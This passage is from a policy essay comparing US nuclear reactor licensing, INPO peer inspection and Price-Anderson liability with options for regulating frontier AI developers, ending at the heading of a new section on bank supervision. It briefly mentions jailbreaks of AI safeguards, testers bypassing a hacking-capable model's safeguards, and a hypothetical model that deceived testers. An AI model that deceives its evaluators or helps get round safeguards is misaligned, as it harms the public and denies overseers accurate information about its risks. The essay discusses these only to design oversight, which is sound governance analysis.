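Congress told the AEC to both encourage and regulate the nuclear industry. In 1955 one commissioner worried that the new technology might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". A year later, the AEC's chairman said he had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking for Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit, although his staff had not finished reviewing it. The AEC's expert committee found too little information to conclude that the plant would be safe, but the AEC granted the permit.

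Part of the fuel later melted. No radiation escaped, and *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) says the accident did not seriously test the plant's layers of protection. The case is therefore better evidence that the AEC had made up its mind in advance than it is for a popular book's claim that Fermi 1 nearly destroyed Detroit.

In the 1960s the AEC's caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by half. Companies complained that the agency was slow, while critics called it lax. In 1974 Congress split it up, making a forerunner of the Department of Energy responsible for promoting nuclear power and the new NRC responsible for safety. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the AEC's "promotional philosophy" remained in key NRC offices.

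The US government already tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. Commerce exists largely to help American business, so a law that simply gave CAISI a veto over releases would repeat the AEC's conflict of interest.

### Applying for a licence

Nearly all the reactors now running in the United States went through a process with two licences, which works roughly like this:

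1. The company applies for a construction permit. It describes the site, the design, and how the plant would behave in an accident.
2. NRC engineers question the company and write their own safety evaluation. A committee of outside experts reviews the application, and the staff also study the environmental effects.
3. The NRC holds a public hearing, which NRC guidance says the law requires before any construction permit.
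4. The company builds the plant and applies for an operating licence. As the NRC explains, it submits a final safety report and a set of technical specifications, the limits within which the plant must run.
5. If the NRC is satisfied, it grants an operating licence, normally for 40 years.

Since 1989 a company has also been able to apply for both licences at once, as the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* explains. Third Way's *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101* reports that 98% of operating plants used the older route.

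The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse to license a reactor without showing that it is dangerous. In January 2022 it turned down an application from Oklo, a company developing small reactors, because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents. Oklo was free to apply again. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could not release a model until it had supplied enough information about the model's risks, even if nobody had found anything wrong with the model.

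The company's argument that its plant is safe is called a safety case. For most of the NRC's history, safety cases have centered on a list of "design-basis accidents", such as a broken cooling pipe, that the plant must withstand without harming the public. Engineers must also provide several independent barriers so that one failure does not release radiation.

People who live near a proposed plant can ask to take part in the hearing and challenge the company's evidence, so somebody can contest an approval as well as a refusal. But hearings take time, and the NRC must hold one even if nobody objects. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Enabling High Volume Licensing of Advanced Nuclear Energy* (2024) lists the compulsory hearing, the safety evaluation and the environmental study as the three steps that most limit how many reactors the NRC can license.

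### How safe is safe enough

Engineers also estimate how often a serious accident will happen. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, takes something that could go wrong and multiplies its frequency by the chance that each safeguard then fails. Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in 20 years, each of its two emergency generators fails one time in 50, and in half of those cases nobody can restore power before the fuel overheats. The frequency of this accident is

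1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/2 = 1 in 100,000 per year.

Engineers add up the chances of many such sequences and compare the total with a target. In 1986 the NRC adopted the goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face, and it set a similar goal for cancer. In practice, its engineers look for a chance of serious damage to the reactor core below about 1 in 10,000 a year. A fleet of 95 reactors that just met this figure would average one such accident about every 105 years.

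The calculation is only as accurate as its assumptions. It treats the two generators as independent, but in 2011 a single tsunami flooded most of the generators at Fukushima in Japan. The NRC calls its 1975 Reactor Safety Study the first full-scale assessment of this kind. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, note that the study relied on uncertain data and overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing equipment. In early 1979, the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary. That March, Three Mile Island had a type of accident that the study had ranked among the most probable. The study's overall risk estimates were unreliable, but working through possible sequences of failures had helped engineers find a real weakness.

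### Inspectors, shutdown orders and courts

Since Three Mile Island, the NRC has stationed two resident inspectors at every plant. They have offices on the site and can walk into the control room unannounced. The NRC normally moves them after seven years at most, to reduce the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. The plants' operators also inspect one another through a private body, INPO.

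If inspectors find a serious problem, the NRC can fine the company, change its licence or order the plant to shut. In March 1979 it ordered five reactors to shut, although no pipe had broken, because engineers had used the same faulty computer program to calculate how the pipes would behave in an earthquake. AI companies also often share methods and software, so a regulator that found a fault in one company's safeguards might well need to check several others.

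Both the company and neighbours who took part in the hearing can appeal to a federal court. Judges usually accept the NRC's technical findings if the agency explains them, but they decide for themselves what the law means. This court review gives much better protection than Anthropic had against the export controls in June.

This system gives the government a veto over the plant and privileged access to it. It also gives inspectors some informal power. A 1994 study commissioned by several electricity companies found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, and 41% of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution from the NRC for refusing its requests. The companies stood to benefit from these findings, but the NRC's own inspector general supported part of the criticism in a 1995 audit, which found that inspectors lacked a clear idea of how to focus on the issues that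 mattered most for safety.

In 2000 the NRC began grading problems by their importance for safety and basing its response on the grade. The change was praised by the industry and by a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticizes the NRC. A published scale makes it harder for an inspector to punish a company for being difficult, and AI inspectors would need one from the start.

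### Time and money

The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Approval of a new design can take longer. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing an application, and the NRC's technical review then took about three and a half years. A frontier AI developer could probably afford that expense, but the delay would probably be too long. If a review of that length had begun in June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, it would have ended in December 2026.

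People disagree about how much the NRC is to blame for the high cost of American reactors. In a May 2025 order, President Trump accused it of "throttling nuclear power development" by guarding against very remote risks. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, which opposes nuclear power, replies that the industry blames regulators for problems inherent in the technology.

There is good evidence that regulation caused delays. Longstreth and colleagues compare two reactors at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. The first received its operating licence six years after its construction permit. The second got its permit in 1974 and was still unfinished when the Three Mile Island accident led the NRC to tighten its rules. It received its operating licence in 1987, 13 years after its permit. Delay is expensive whoever causes it, because a company that borrows $5 billion at 10% interest owes about $8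 billion after five years.

But costs had begun to climb and orders had slowed before Three Mile Island. Later, cheap gas made new reactors unattractive, and the country lost many of the suppliers and skilled workers it needed to build them. The two newest reactors at Vogtle in Georgia were licensed in 2012 but didn't start commercial operation until 2023 and 2024, and they cost more than twice the original estimate. Their builders started with an unfinished design and an inexperienced workforce, and their main contractor went bankrupt. Existing plants ran just over 60% of the time in the 1980s and more than 90% after 2000, under the same regulator. Regulation probably explains a good part of the delays of the 1980s, but much less of what went wrong at Vogtle.

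The Beaver Valley problem may be easier to avoid with AI. A company trains a model in months, so a regulator could usually keep the rules unchanged until training was finished. The delay while the company waited for approval would be a bigger problem.

### The NRC and the president

Congress gave the NRC five commissioners with staggered five-year terms and allowed no more than three from one party. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, not for making a safety decision the president disliked. The NRC still came under political pressure. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut its budget by a third unless it changed how it regulated.

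That protection weakened quickly in 2025. In February Trump gave the White House budget office oversight of rules from previously independent agencies. In May he ordered the NRC to revise all its regulations and to decide on any new reactor within 18 months. He also asked it to reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk. In June he fired NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson.

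On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the firing of Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). By six votes to three, it overruled a 1935 precedent and held that the president may remove at will officials who exercise executive power. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the dissenting justices listed the NRC among the agencies that would lose their protection. The Court treated the Federal Reserve separately because it resembles the country's early national banks. The law professor Jud Mathews concludes in *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the NRC has no comparable history to rely on. A new AI agency would also lack such a history.

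The Court's argument rests partly on democratic accountability. Voters choose the president and can punish him for what his officials do, while officials free of the president often answer to members of Congress instead. Domenici's threat is an example. The Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* argues that the NRC must be independent of the industry but that its independence from the rest of the government is more complicated.

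Mathews thinks accidents are now more likely unless companies, insurers, Congress and the NRC respond. He worries most that an overworked agency will approve new designs because the president wants reactors quickly. For AI, another danger is that a president could press officials to block a company he disliked.

Congress can still limit the decisions of an AI regulator, even if it cannot protect the regulator's head from being fired. The Plan B ruling depended on a separate scientific finding, and a president who can fire the head of an agency might now prevent such a finding. A law could require career scientists to publish their assessment before any political appointee decides, and let a court reverse a decision that ignores the assessment without good reason.

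### AI companies and reactor safety

The AI industry has added to the pressure on nuclear regulators. Guerra and Khlaaf report that AI companies have sought between five and fifty gigawatts of extra power by 2028. A large reactor produces about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop, so new plants could not meet that demand unless they were developed far faster than usual. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that governments are relaxing established safety standards to try to meet the demand. One of the orders Trump signed in May 2025 mentioned a global race in AI, and another directed the Energy Department to treat AI data centres at its sites as critical defence facilities.

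Some AI companies and their leaders also have a financial interest in new reactors. Sam Altman of OpenAI chaired Oklo until 2025. Guerra and Khlaaf warn that such investments may create conflicts of interest.

The campaign to loosen the rules began before AI companies made it more urgent. Electricity companies had complained about the NRC for decades, and in 2024 Congress passed a law to speed up licensing with large majorities from both parties. Experts also disagree about the danger of very low doses of radiation, though Guerra and Khlaaf are right that the main international bodies still support the cautious assumption. The companies an AI regulator supervised would presumably make the same argument about a race.

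### What an AI safety case can prove

A developer that had to prove its model safe could show either that the model lacks a dangerous ability, even when skilled testers try hard to bring it out, or that the model has the ability but its safeguards stop people from using it. If the model can hack, the developer could show only the second.

A regulator could apply the nuclear method to AI by multiplying four probabilities: that an attacker tries to use the model, that the safeguards fail, that the model's help makes a real difference, and that the attack succeeds. Engineers know how often pumps and generators fail because they have watched thousands of them for decades, but nobody has such records for AI attacks. If two experts differ by a factor of three on each probability, their answers may differ by a factor of 81. There is also no accepted target to compare the answer with.

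More testing provides only limited assurance. If N random attempts to break a safeguard all fail, testers can be 95% confident that the safeguard's true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ N. To show a rate below one in a million, they would need about three million attempts. Even then, the result would apply only to attempts like theirs. Unlike failures in a generator, failures in an AI safeguard can be caused by attackers who look for new ways to break it, and once one of them finds a jailbreak that works, others can copy it.

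This is a serious objection to numerical targets, but licensing can work without them. American officials licensed most of today's reactors for construction before the NRC had numerical safety goals. They relied on lists of accidents that a plant had to withstand and on independent barriers. An AI regulator could begin similarly, with a published list of "design-basis attacks". The developer would have to show that its safeguards withstand each attack, that a second barrier works if the first fails, and that it can cut off a user within minutes. The developer could prove all this and an inspector could check it, but the developer could not prove that nobody will invent an attack missing from the list. The licence would therefore have to depend partly on monitoring after release.

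### Licensing the company

An NRC licence names both a company and a plant. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that AI law should apply to the company and not be triggered by a particular model. They suggest, for example, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Their main reason is that models are hard to define and measure. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 training operations. Models like it perform better when they use more computing power to answer a question, but a training threshold does not count that computing power. Developers also combine models and update them after release, so officials might never agree on what counts as a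 new model.

An AI company can also create dangers that testing a single model would not reveal. It may fail to guard an important research secret, hire a saboteur, or use a powerful model internally for months. Nuclear inspectors look at training, security and management for much the same reason. After Three Mile Island, investigators found that poorly prepared operators had made a fairly small equipment failure much worse.

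Spending is a poor guide to which companies to regulate once dangerous abilities become cheap to develop. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, and say that smaller developers might then need a different kind of regulation. They mention a nuclear-style licence only as the strictest rule that could apply to a covered company, and do not recommend it. The mildest rule would only require companies to disclose what they know about the risks.

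Licensing AI companies may carry a greater risk of government control than licensing individual models. An agency that refuses to license one model leaves the rest of the business running, but suspending a company's licence could close it within days, and the threat alone might make its managers agree to almost anything. It would be safer to impose inspection and reporting requirements by company, but limit any ban to the model or practice that officials have shown to be dangerous.

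### Anthropic's proposal of June 2026

Amodei compares today's AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and would model its regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before airlines may fly them. He thinks stricter rules may become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI comes to resemble nuclear material that can be made into weapons. His essay calls for mandatory testing by a qualified third party in four risk areas, and would limit the power to block a release to those same areas.

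The framework Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is more cautious. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. They would publish test results with each major release and a risk report at least every six months. An outside evaluator would review their work "regularly", but not necessarily before each release.

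Anthropic offers several options for the blocking power. In one of them, a government agency could act only if:

- the company had not completed the required reports or evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the company's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

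The agency could then seek fines or stop the company from releasing further models until it corrected the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already on sale. Anthropic suggests that, to prevent abuse, the agency might have to sue instead of issuing orders, or might not be allowed to rely on its own estimate of the risk. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike, and could not favour or punish a company for unrelated reasons.

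| | NRC licence | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Before release or operation | The company needs permission | The company does not need permission |
| Burden of proof | The company must prove safety | The agency must show a violation |
| Who assesses the risk | The NRC's own engineers | The company and an outside evaluator |
| If the review is late | The plant stays shut | The model can still go on sale |

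These limits would have made the measures of 2026 much harder to carry out under the new law. An official could not have used the law to punish Anthropic over a military contract. But the framework protects the public less well than a nuclear licence does, because an agency whose own scientists had discovered a grave danger might have to wait for somebody else to report it. Anthropic would benefit from that restraint, which is a reason to examine it closely, though the company also says that ideally a government agency could do the evaluations itself.

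Deadlines raise a similar problem. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, criticizes a different proposal, under which CAISI would have to test each model before release but could not block it. If the tests ran late, the developer could go ahead anyway, so an understaffed agency would have almost no influence. If a late review blocked the model instead, officials could stop a release by doing nothing. A reasonable compromise might be to let the release go ahead after the deadline unless the agency persuades a judge to grant a short extension.

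Even modest versions of these ideas face political resistance. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills on frontier AI had failed, while bills closer to companies' existing practices had become law.

### The hacking model under a reactor-style licence

The company with the model that can hack into banks and hospitals would have needed a permit before training it. Nobody could know exactly what the model would be able to do at that stage, but the regulator could still ask how the company would guard the weights, when it would test for dangerous abilities, and who inside the company could use the model.

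After training, the company would submit its safety case for releasing the model to the public. Government testers or private evaluators would try the listed attacks. If they got past the safeguards in two days, the regulator could refuse public access but license the model for security teams the company had checked, with conditions such as monitoring for misuse and a fast way to cut off access. This is close to what Anthropic chose for Mythos Preview, except that a public body would set the conditions and give reasons.

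Hospitals left off the list could object at a hearing, and so could banks that thought the list was too long. The regulator would have to hear some of the evidence in private, because a public account of how testers bypassed the safeguards would help criminals. The process would have to finish within weeks, which is much faster than NRC licensing.

If the company later won approval for a public version and someone found a jailbreak, the regulator could order the company to suspend that version for everyone while security teams kept theirs. The export controls of June 2026 did not let the Commerce Department act that precisely. A suspension order would not work after an open-weight release, so the regulator would have to be much stricter before approving one.

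Under Anthropic's framework, the company could start selling access without waiting for approval. If its own tests had found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, the agency could go to court at once. If the tests had missed the risk, criminals might use the model for weeks or months before an evaluator noticed. This would leave the company freer but expose its customers and other internet users to more of the risk.

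The intelligence agency would have to buy access like any other customer, except perhaps in an emergency declared by Congress. If officials tried to bargain for more access during the review, a deadline, a published safety finding and a quick appeal would help the company resist. But since *Slaughter*, a president could fire a regulator who refused to go along.

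## Peer inspection, insurance and liability in nuclear power

The NRC regulates American reactor operators, who also inspect one another through a private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Congress requires them to share the cost of any serious accident. Most of the inspectors and insurers work for private companies, so this part of nuclear regulation appeals to people who want strict rules for AI but fear giving officials more power.

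### One INPO evaluation

The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island told the industry in 1979 to set and police its own standards of excellence, and the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) two months later. Its directors are senior executives of those companies, which fund it according to how many reactors they own. INPO can match the industry's salaries, which a public agency can rarely do. It is not allowed to lobby for nuclear power.

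The commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. According to its chapter *Changing Business as Usual*, INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each site every two years. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies for that one visit. They spend two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watch the staff at work and in simulator exercises. Writing the report and reviewing it with INPO's president takes up to two more weeks. INPO discourages checklists because a plant can follow every rule and still have careless staff.

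INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. In 2010 about 40% of sites had a 1, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4. A 5 leads to a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president reads out every site's grade to the companies' chief executives in a private room. Anyone whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, the president announces only the plants with a 1. Michael Morris, who then ran American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his nuclear plant but knew less about what was happening at two of his coal-fired units, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*.

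The grade also affects what a company pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the operators own jointly, insures them against damage to their own plants. Its staff can read the grades at INPO's office but can't take copies, and they charge well-rated plants less. NEIL expects its customers to belong to INPO or prove that they have equally good oversight, and by 2010 no operator had tried to prove it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* adds that every site must carry at least $1.06 billion of this insurance and that only NEIL sells it. INPO membership is legally voluntary, but an operator that left could lose its insurance and then its licence.

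INPO meets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) four times a year and warns it about serious problems at particular plants. NRC staff may read INPO's evaluation reports but must keep them from the public. Under the NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with INPO, the agency leaves most corrections to INPO and steps in only when it has no other reasonable way to deal with a significant safety problem. The agreement isn't legally binding, so the NRC can depart from it whenever it thinks it must.

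INPO built its reputation at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where some employees slept on the job. From December 1984 its inspectors repeatedly reported problems, and INPO followed up with letters, meetings and extra inspections. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in 1987. A panel of industry executives convened by INPO then condemned the restart plan submitted by the owner, Philadelphia Electric, and several of the company's top managers lost their jobs. People in the industry remember this as proof of INPO's influence, but it is equally good evidence that peer pressure can fail without a regulator's backing, since INPO had been complaining for more than two years when the NRC acted.

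### Why operators police one another

*Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 study based on more than a hundred interviews, explains why competing and neighbouring power companies put up with peer inspection. Before Three Mile Island, each company had run its plants as "an island unto itself". After the accident, executives realised that the public and politicians would blame all of them for the worst operator's mistakes. A well-run company could lose its business because of another company's mistakes, so it had a selfish reason to make sure that other companies' plants were safe.

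The results look good. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reported in 2010 that a typical American reactor had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the 1980s to none, and that plant workers' exposure to radiation had fallen by a factor of six. INPO was not solely responsible, because the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979 and the companies had a commercial motive. An INPO executive estimates that recovering from a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so the measures that make a reactor safer often make it more profitable. This is less true of AI, where a safeguard that blocks dangerous requests will also block some paying customers.

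The Union of Concerned Scientists has at times accused INPO of inspecting plants without enough rigour, and has questioned whether a body the industry pays for can be impartial. INPO also keeps its ratings and discussions confidential, which lets chief executives speak frankly but means that families living near a plant rated 4 never find out about the rating.

Electricity companies have policed themselves much less successfully without a strong regulator behind them. They opposed federal rules on coal ash, the toxic residue of burning coal, and offered a voluntary plan instead. The Environmental Protection Agency then held back from regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water. The dam's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear reactors under INPO's peer inspection and NRC regulation, but its handling of coal ash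 had hardly any outside check.

### Who pays after a reactor accident

In the 1950s, electricity companies were unwilling to build reactors unless somebody limited what an accident could cost them. Congress set a limit in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has since extended to 2065. An operator must take on all liability for harm to the public, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, the operator also gives up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. The NRC decides whether an accident was severe enough for this, and it decided that Three Mile Island was not.

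Every site with a large reactor must have $500 million of liability insurance, which costs an average of $1.5 million a year per site. If an accident causes more damage than that, the operators of all large reactors share the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay this after the accident, not into a fund beforehand. The regulations in eCFR's *Subpart B* limit the payments to about $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, and let the NRC suspend or revoke the licence of an operator without enough cover.

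Suppose an accident at one reactor does $10 billion of damage to the public. The site's own insurance pays the first $500 million. There are 95 reactors in the pool, so each one owes

($10 billion − $0.5 billion) ÷ 95 = $100 million.

A company with 20 reactors would owe $2 billion for an accident at another company's plant. Because payments are limited each year, the last ones would arrive in the fifth year. Damage of $20 billion would exhaust the pool, even with the 5% surcharge that operators would then have to pay.

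| Layer | $10 billion accident | $20 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance of the site | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Charge on all 95 reactors | $9.5 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | None | $0.8 billion |
| Left for Congress to decide | None | $3.7 billion |

Congress has promised only to consider what further help is needed above the cap, although people often say that the government pays for everything beyond it. The Act doesn't name a source for the money. European governments have been more explicit about who pays. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), at least €700 million under the Paris Convention comes from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned, and €300 million from the member states together.

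No American accident has exhausted the first layer of insurance. Three Mile Island, the most expensive, cost the insurers about $71 million. But the Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to press reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion, and victims would have to wait for Congress to provide the remaining $42 billion or more.

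### Reactor startups outside INPO

Every American company with a working nuclear power plant belongs to INPO, but many companies that want to build new kinds of reactor do not. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) looked at nine companies in an Energy Department programme for advanced reactors. Only one, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join, three others said they might, and four gave no answer.

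The startups have some reason to hesitate. INPO developed its methods for large conventional plants, and most of the startups have no plant to inspect yet. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee very small reactors. But INPO also reported agreements or early talks with a dozen other companies, so the reluctance may be temporary.

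The timing is still unfortunate, because in March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, together with other recent and proposed cuts, reduce its routine inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has defended much of the agency's reorganization by pointing to the industry's own safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That may be a fair reason to inspect long-standing INPO members less often, but it doesn't apply to companies that haven't joined.

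The insurance rules also give these companies less reason to join. The owner of a reactor under 100 megawatts, the size many startups plan to build, needs at most $74 million of liability cover and owes nothing for accidents at other reactors. If a small reactor has an accident, the government pays for damage above the required insurance, up to a total of $560 million. The big operators would therefore not have to help pay for a startup's accident, although the public would probably be angry at them too.

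### Rivals as inspectors

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied nuclear power and aviation and concluded that industry bodies had been key to making both safer. They think AI developers could use their own expertise and resources in a similar way. Five of their seven recommendations are for industry consortia and two are for national regulators, so they evidently don't expect companies to ensure safety on their own.

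Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members share research on safety testing and information about threats, much as INPO circulates lessons from one plant to the others. But the founders did not set it up to inspect members' offices or grade their safety. It also had no insurer to use such grades, and no regulator like the NRC to turn to if a member ignored it.

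Adding those features would be difficult, mainly because AI developers compete directly. Reactor operators mostly sell electricity in different regions and use a small number of well-known designs, so an engineer from Georgia who inspects a plant in Pennsylvania can learn little that would hurt its owner. An engineer from Google who spent two weeks inside Anthropic might learn its most valuable secrets. The oil spill commission saw the same problem in offshore drilling, where companies guard their technology. It also noted that executives would want assurances that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims.

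An AI version of INPO could staff its visiting teams with permanent employees, academics and retired engineers instead of people from rival companies. This would protect secrets, but the inspectors would soon fall behind, because so much of the current expertise is inside the companies. Visits every two years would also be too infrequent. Developers now release several models in that time, so inspectors would have to examine how a company tests and guards its models in general, and make quicker checks on each new one.

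AI companies' dependence on one another also differs from what Rees described. Bhardwaj's October 2026 opinion article, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, calls the largest AI firms "hostages of one another", partly because a company may feel compelled to follow a reckless rival. A nuclear operator who fears an accident at another plant has a reason to make that plant safer, whereas an AI developer who fears losing a race has a reason to copy a rival's shortcuts. Both pressures exist in AI, but the pressure to copy shortcuts is probably stronger in the months before a launch. RAND reports that competitive pressure raises doubts about whether self-regulation would be enough to secure frontier AI.

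The events of 2026 give some support to each side. After officials took action over the jailbreak of Anthropic's model in June, OpenAI had to limit its own launch within two weeks, so one company's safety problem seemed to spread to another. But when the Pentagon turned against Anthropic in February, OpenAI gained an agreement with the Pentagon. A developer can't be sure whether a competitor's trouble will lose it customers or bring it new ones. A large disaster might settle the question, as Three Mile Island did for reactors, but nobody should rely on one happening.

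Companies may also be tempted to hide faults, because if one admits to its rivals that its model deceived testers, the news may reach the press or a plaintiff's lawyer. American aviation has a partial answer. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and the Federal Aviation Administration usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. AI engineers could have a similar system for near misses, but it would work best for honest mistakes and much less well if the chief executive had decided to keep quiet. INPO deals with that case by sending people to inspect the plants.

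The oil industry's response to the commission shows how easily companies can weaken the model when they copy it. The commission had warned oil companies not to put a safety institute under the American Petroleum Institute, their lobbying organization, but in 2011 they created the Center for Offshore Safety inside it.

### Nuclear liability for AI

Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes applying nuclear power's liability and insurance rules to AI. If an AI model caused a catastrophe, or easily could have caused one, its developer alone would be liable, even without proof of negligence. That liability would be capped, and the developer would have to carry insurance for it. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor their customers and press for better safety practices, but does not regard them as a substitute for regulation.

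Such a law would spare victims from having to work out whom to sue. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital now, the hospital has to decide whether to sue the criminals, the developer or the company that sold the software, and each will blame the others. Price-Anderson covers accidents that result from theft or sabotage. Under a similar rule, a developer would have to pay even if the attackers had stolen the weights, which would give it a strong reason to guard them. The rule would be harder to apply to open-weight models, because a developer might stop publishing weights if it had to insure against everything strangers did with them.

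Insurers have reason to be wary of covering AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that nuclear insurers seem to price their risks successfully and put considerable effort into assessing each site. But they have had unusual advantages. A single pool of insurers holds a monopoly on liability cover, so it can spread a large loss over many years of future premiums. Policy limits cap what it pays for the worst accidents, and it has decades of data from similar reactors. AI insurers have no such data, and one flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day.

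Insurers would also need to know which events they were covering. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover each level of severity requires. Inspectors can measure a release of radiation, but it may take months to find out whether a blackout began with an AI agent, a human hacker or a badly maintained transformer. If an official has to declare that an incident qualifies, as the NRC does for severe nuclear accidents, the decision could shift billions of dollars from one party to another.

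The shared pool is the hardest part to copy because there are so few frontier developers. If six of them had to raise the $15 billion that the owners of 95 reactors can raise now, each would owe $2.5 billion. Alphabet could pay that without much trouble, but the charge might ruin a smaller developer that had done nothing wrong. Congress could set the charges by revenue instead. Either way, each developer would have a direct financial interest in its rivals' safety, which is the best argument for having a pool. A developer might also use that interest as an excuse to demand that a rival delay a launch.

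### Does a cap subsidize danger?

Critics of Price-Anderson say that the cap is a subsidy, because operators don't have to insure against the worst accidents. The same objection would apply to AI, perhaps with more force. Imagine a safeguard that costs $500 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. It is worth $1 billion to the public:

1% × $100 billion = $1 billion.

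If the whole industry cannot owe more than $16.3 billion, the safeguard saves it only 1% of that, or $163 million. The developers would be better off taking the risk, unless a regulator made them install the safeguard.

Supporters of the cap reply that operators provide a secure source of compensation in return, which victims might otherwise lack or have to wait for. Bankruptcy limits liability anyway. A company with $5 billion in assets can't pay for $100 billion of damage, and its shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. Victims of such a company would get more from compulsory insurance with a cap of $16 billion than from unlimited liability without insurance. But if the company were as rich as Alphabet, the cap might protect its shareholders at the victims' expense.

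The case for a cap on liability depends on who is being insured, and Congress could set the cap high enough to matter to the richest developers. It could also remove the cap for a company that hid test results or ignored a regulator's order. No figure would work for the disasters that worry people most, because an AI system that killed a large part of humanity could leave nobody to collect the money. Liability can make companies more careful to prevent hacked hospitals and power cuts, but it can do little to prevent extinction except through the habits of caution that companies might form in the process.

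### What would still need the government

Private inspection and insurance involve no government ownership and don't let officials control how anyone uses a model. INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but in its first 15 years it persuaded several companies to shut plants or delay opening them. The NRC has some privileged access because its staff can read INPO's evaluations. A similar arrangement could be a useful compromise in AI, letting officials learn about a company's safety problems without holding copies of its models.

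The system still relies on public authority. Congress made the insurance compulsory and set the liability rules, courts hear the claims, and the NRC can take away a licence. Without similar laws, an AI company that disliked its grade could leave the industry body and keep operating, and it could go uninsured if its customers accepted that. A government could require AI developers to join an inspection body and carry insurance without creating an agency to approve each model, but someone would need the power to act against a developer that refused.

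Suppose the company whose model can hack into banks and hospitals joins such a scheme. Inspectors find a way around its safeguards in two days and give it a 4. The chief executive has to explain this to the heads of five rival companies, who know that a disaster could bring new restrictions on all of them, but also that a delay would give them time to catch up. The insurer then doubles the premium or refuses to cover a public launch.

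If the law requires insurance, an insurer's refusal to cover a model blocks it as effectively as an official's veto. No politician has interfered, which is a real advantage after what happened to Anthropic in 2026. But the insurer may have acted on a confidential inspection grade, and it would not have to explain itself to the public or consider the hospitals that wanted the model to check their own systems. Congress would need to give the company a right of appeal and probably create a public insurer in case every private one refused.

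## How banks and brokers are supervised

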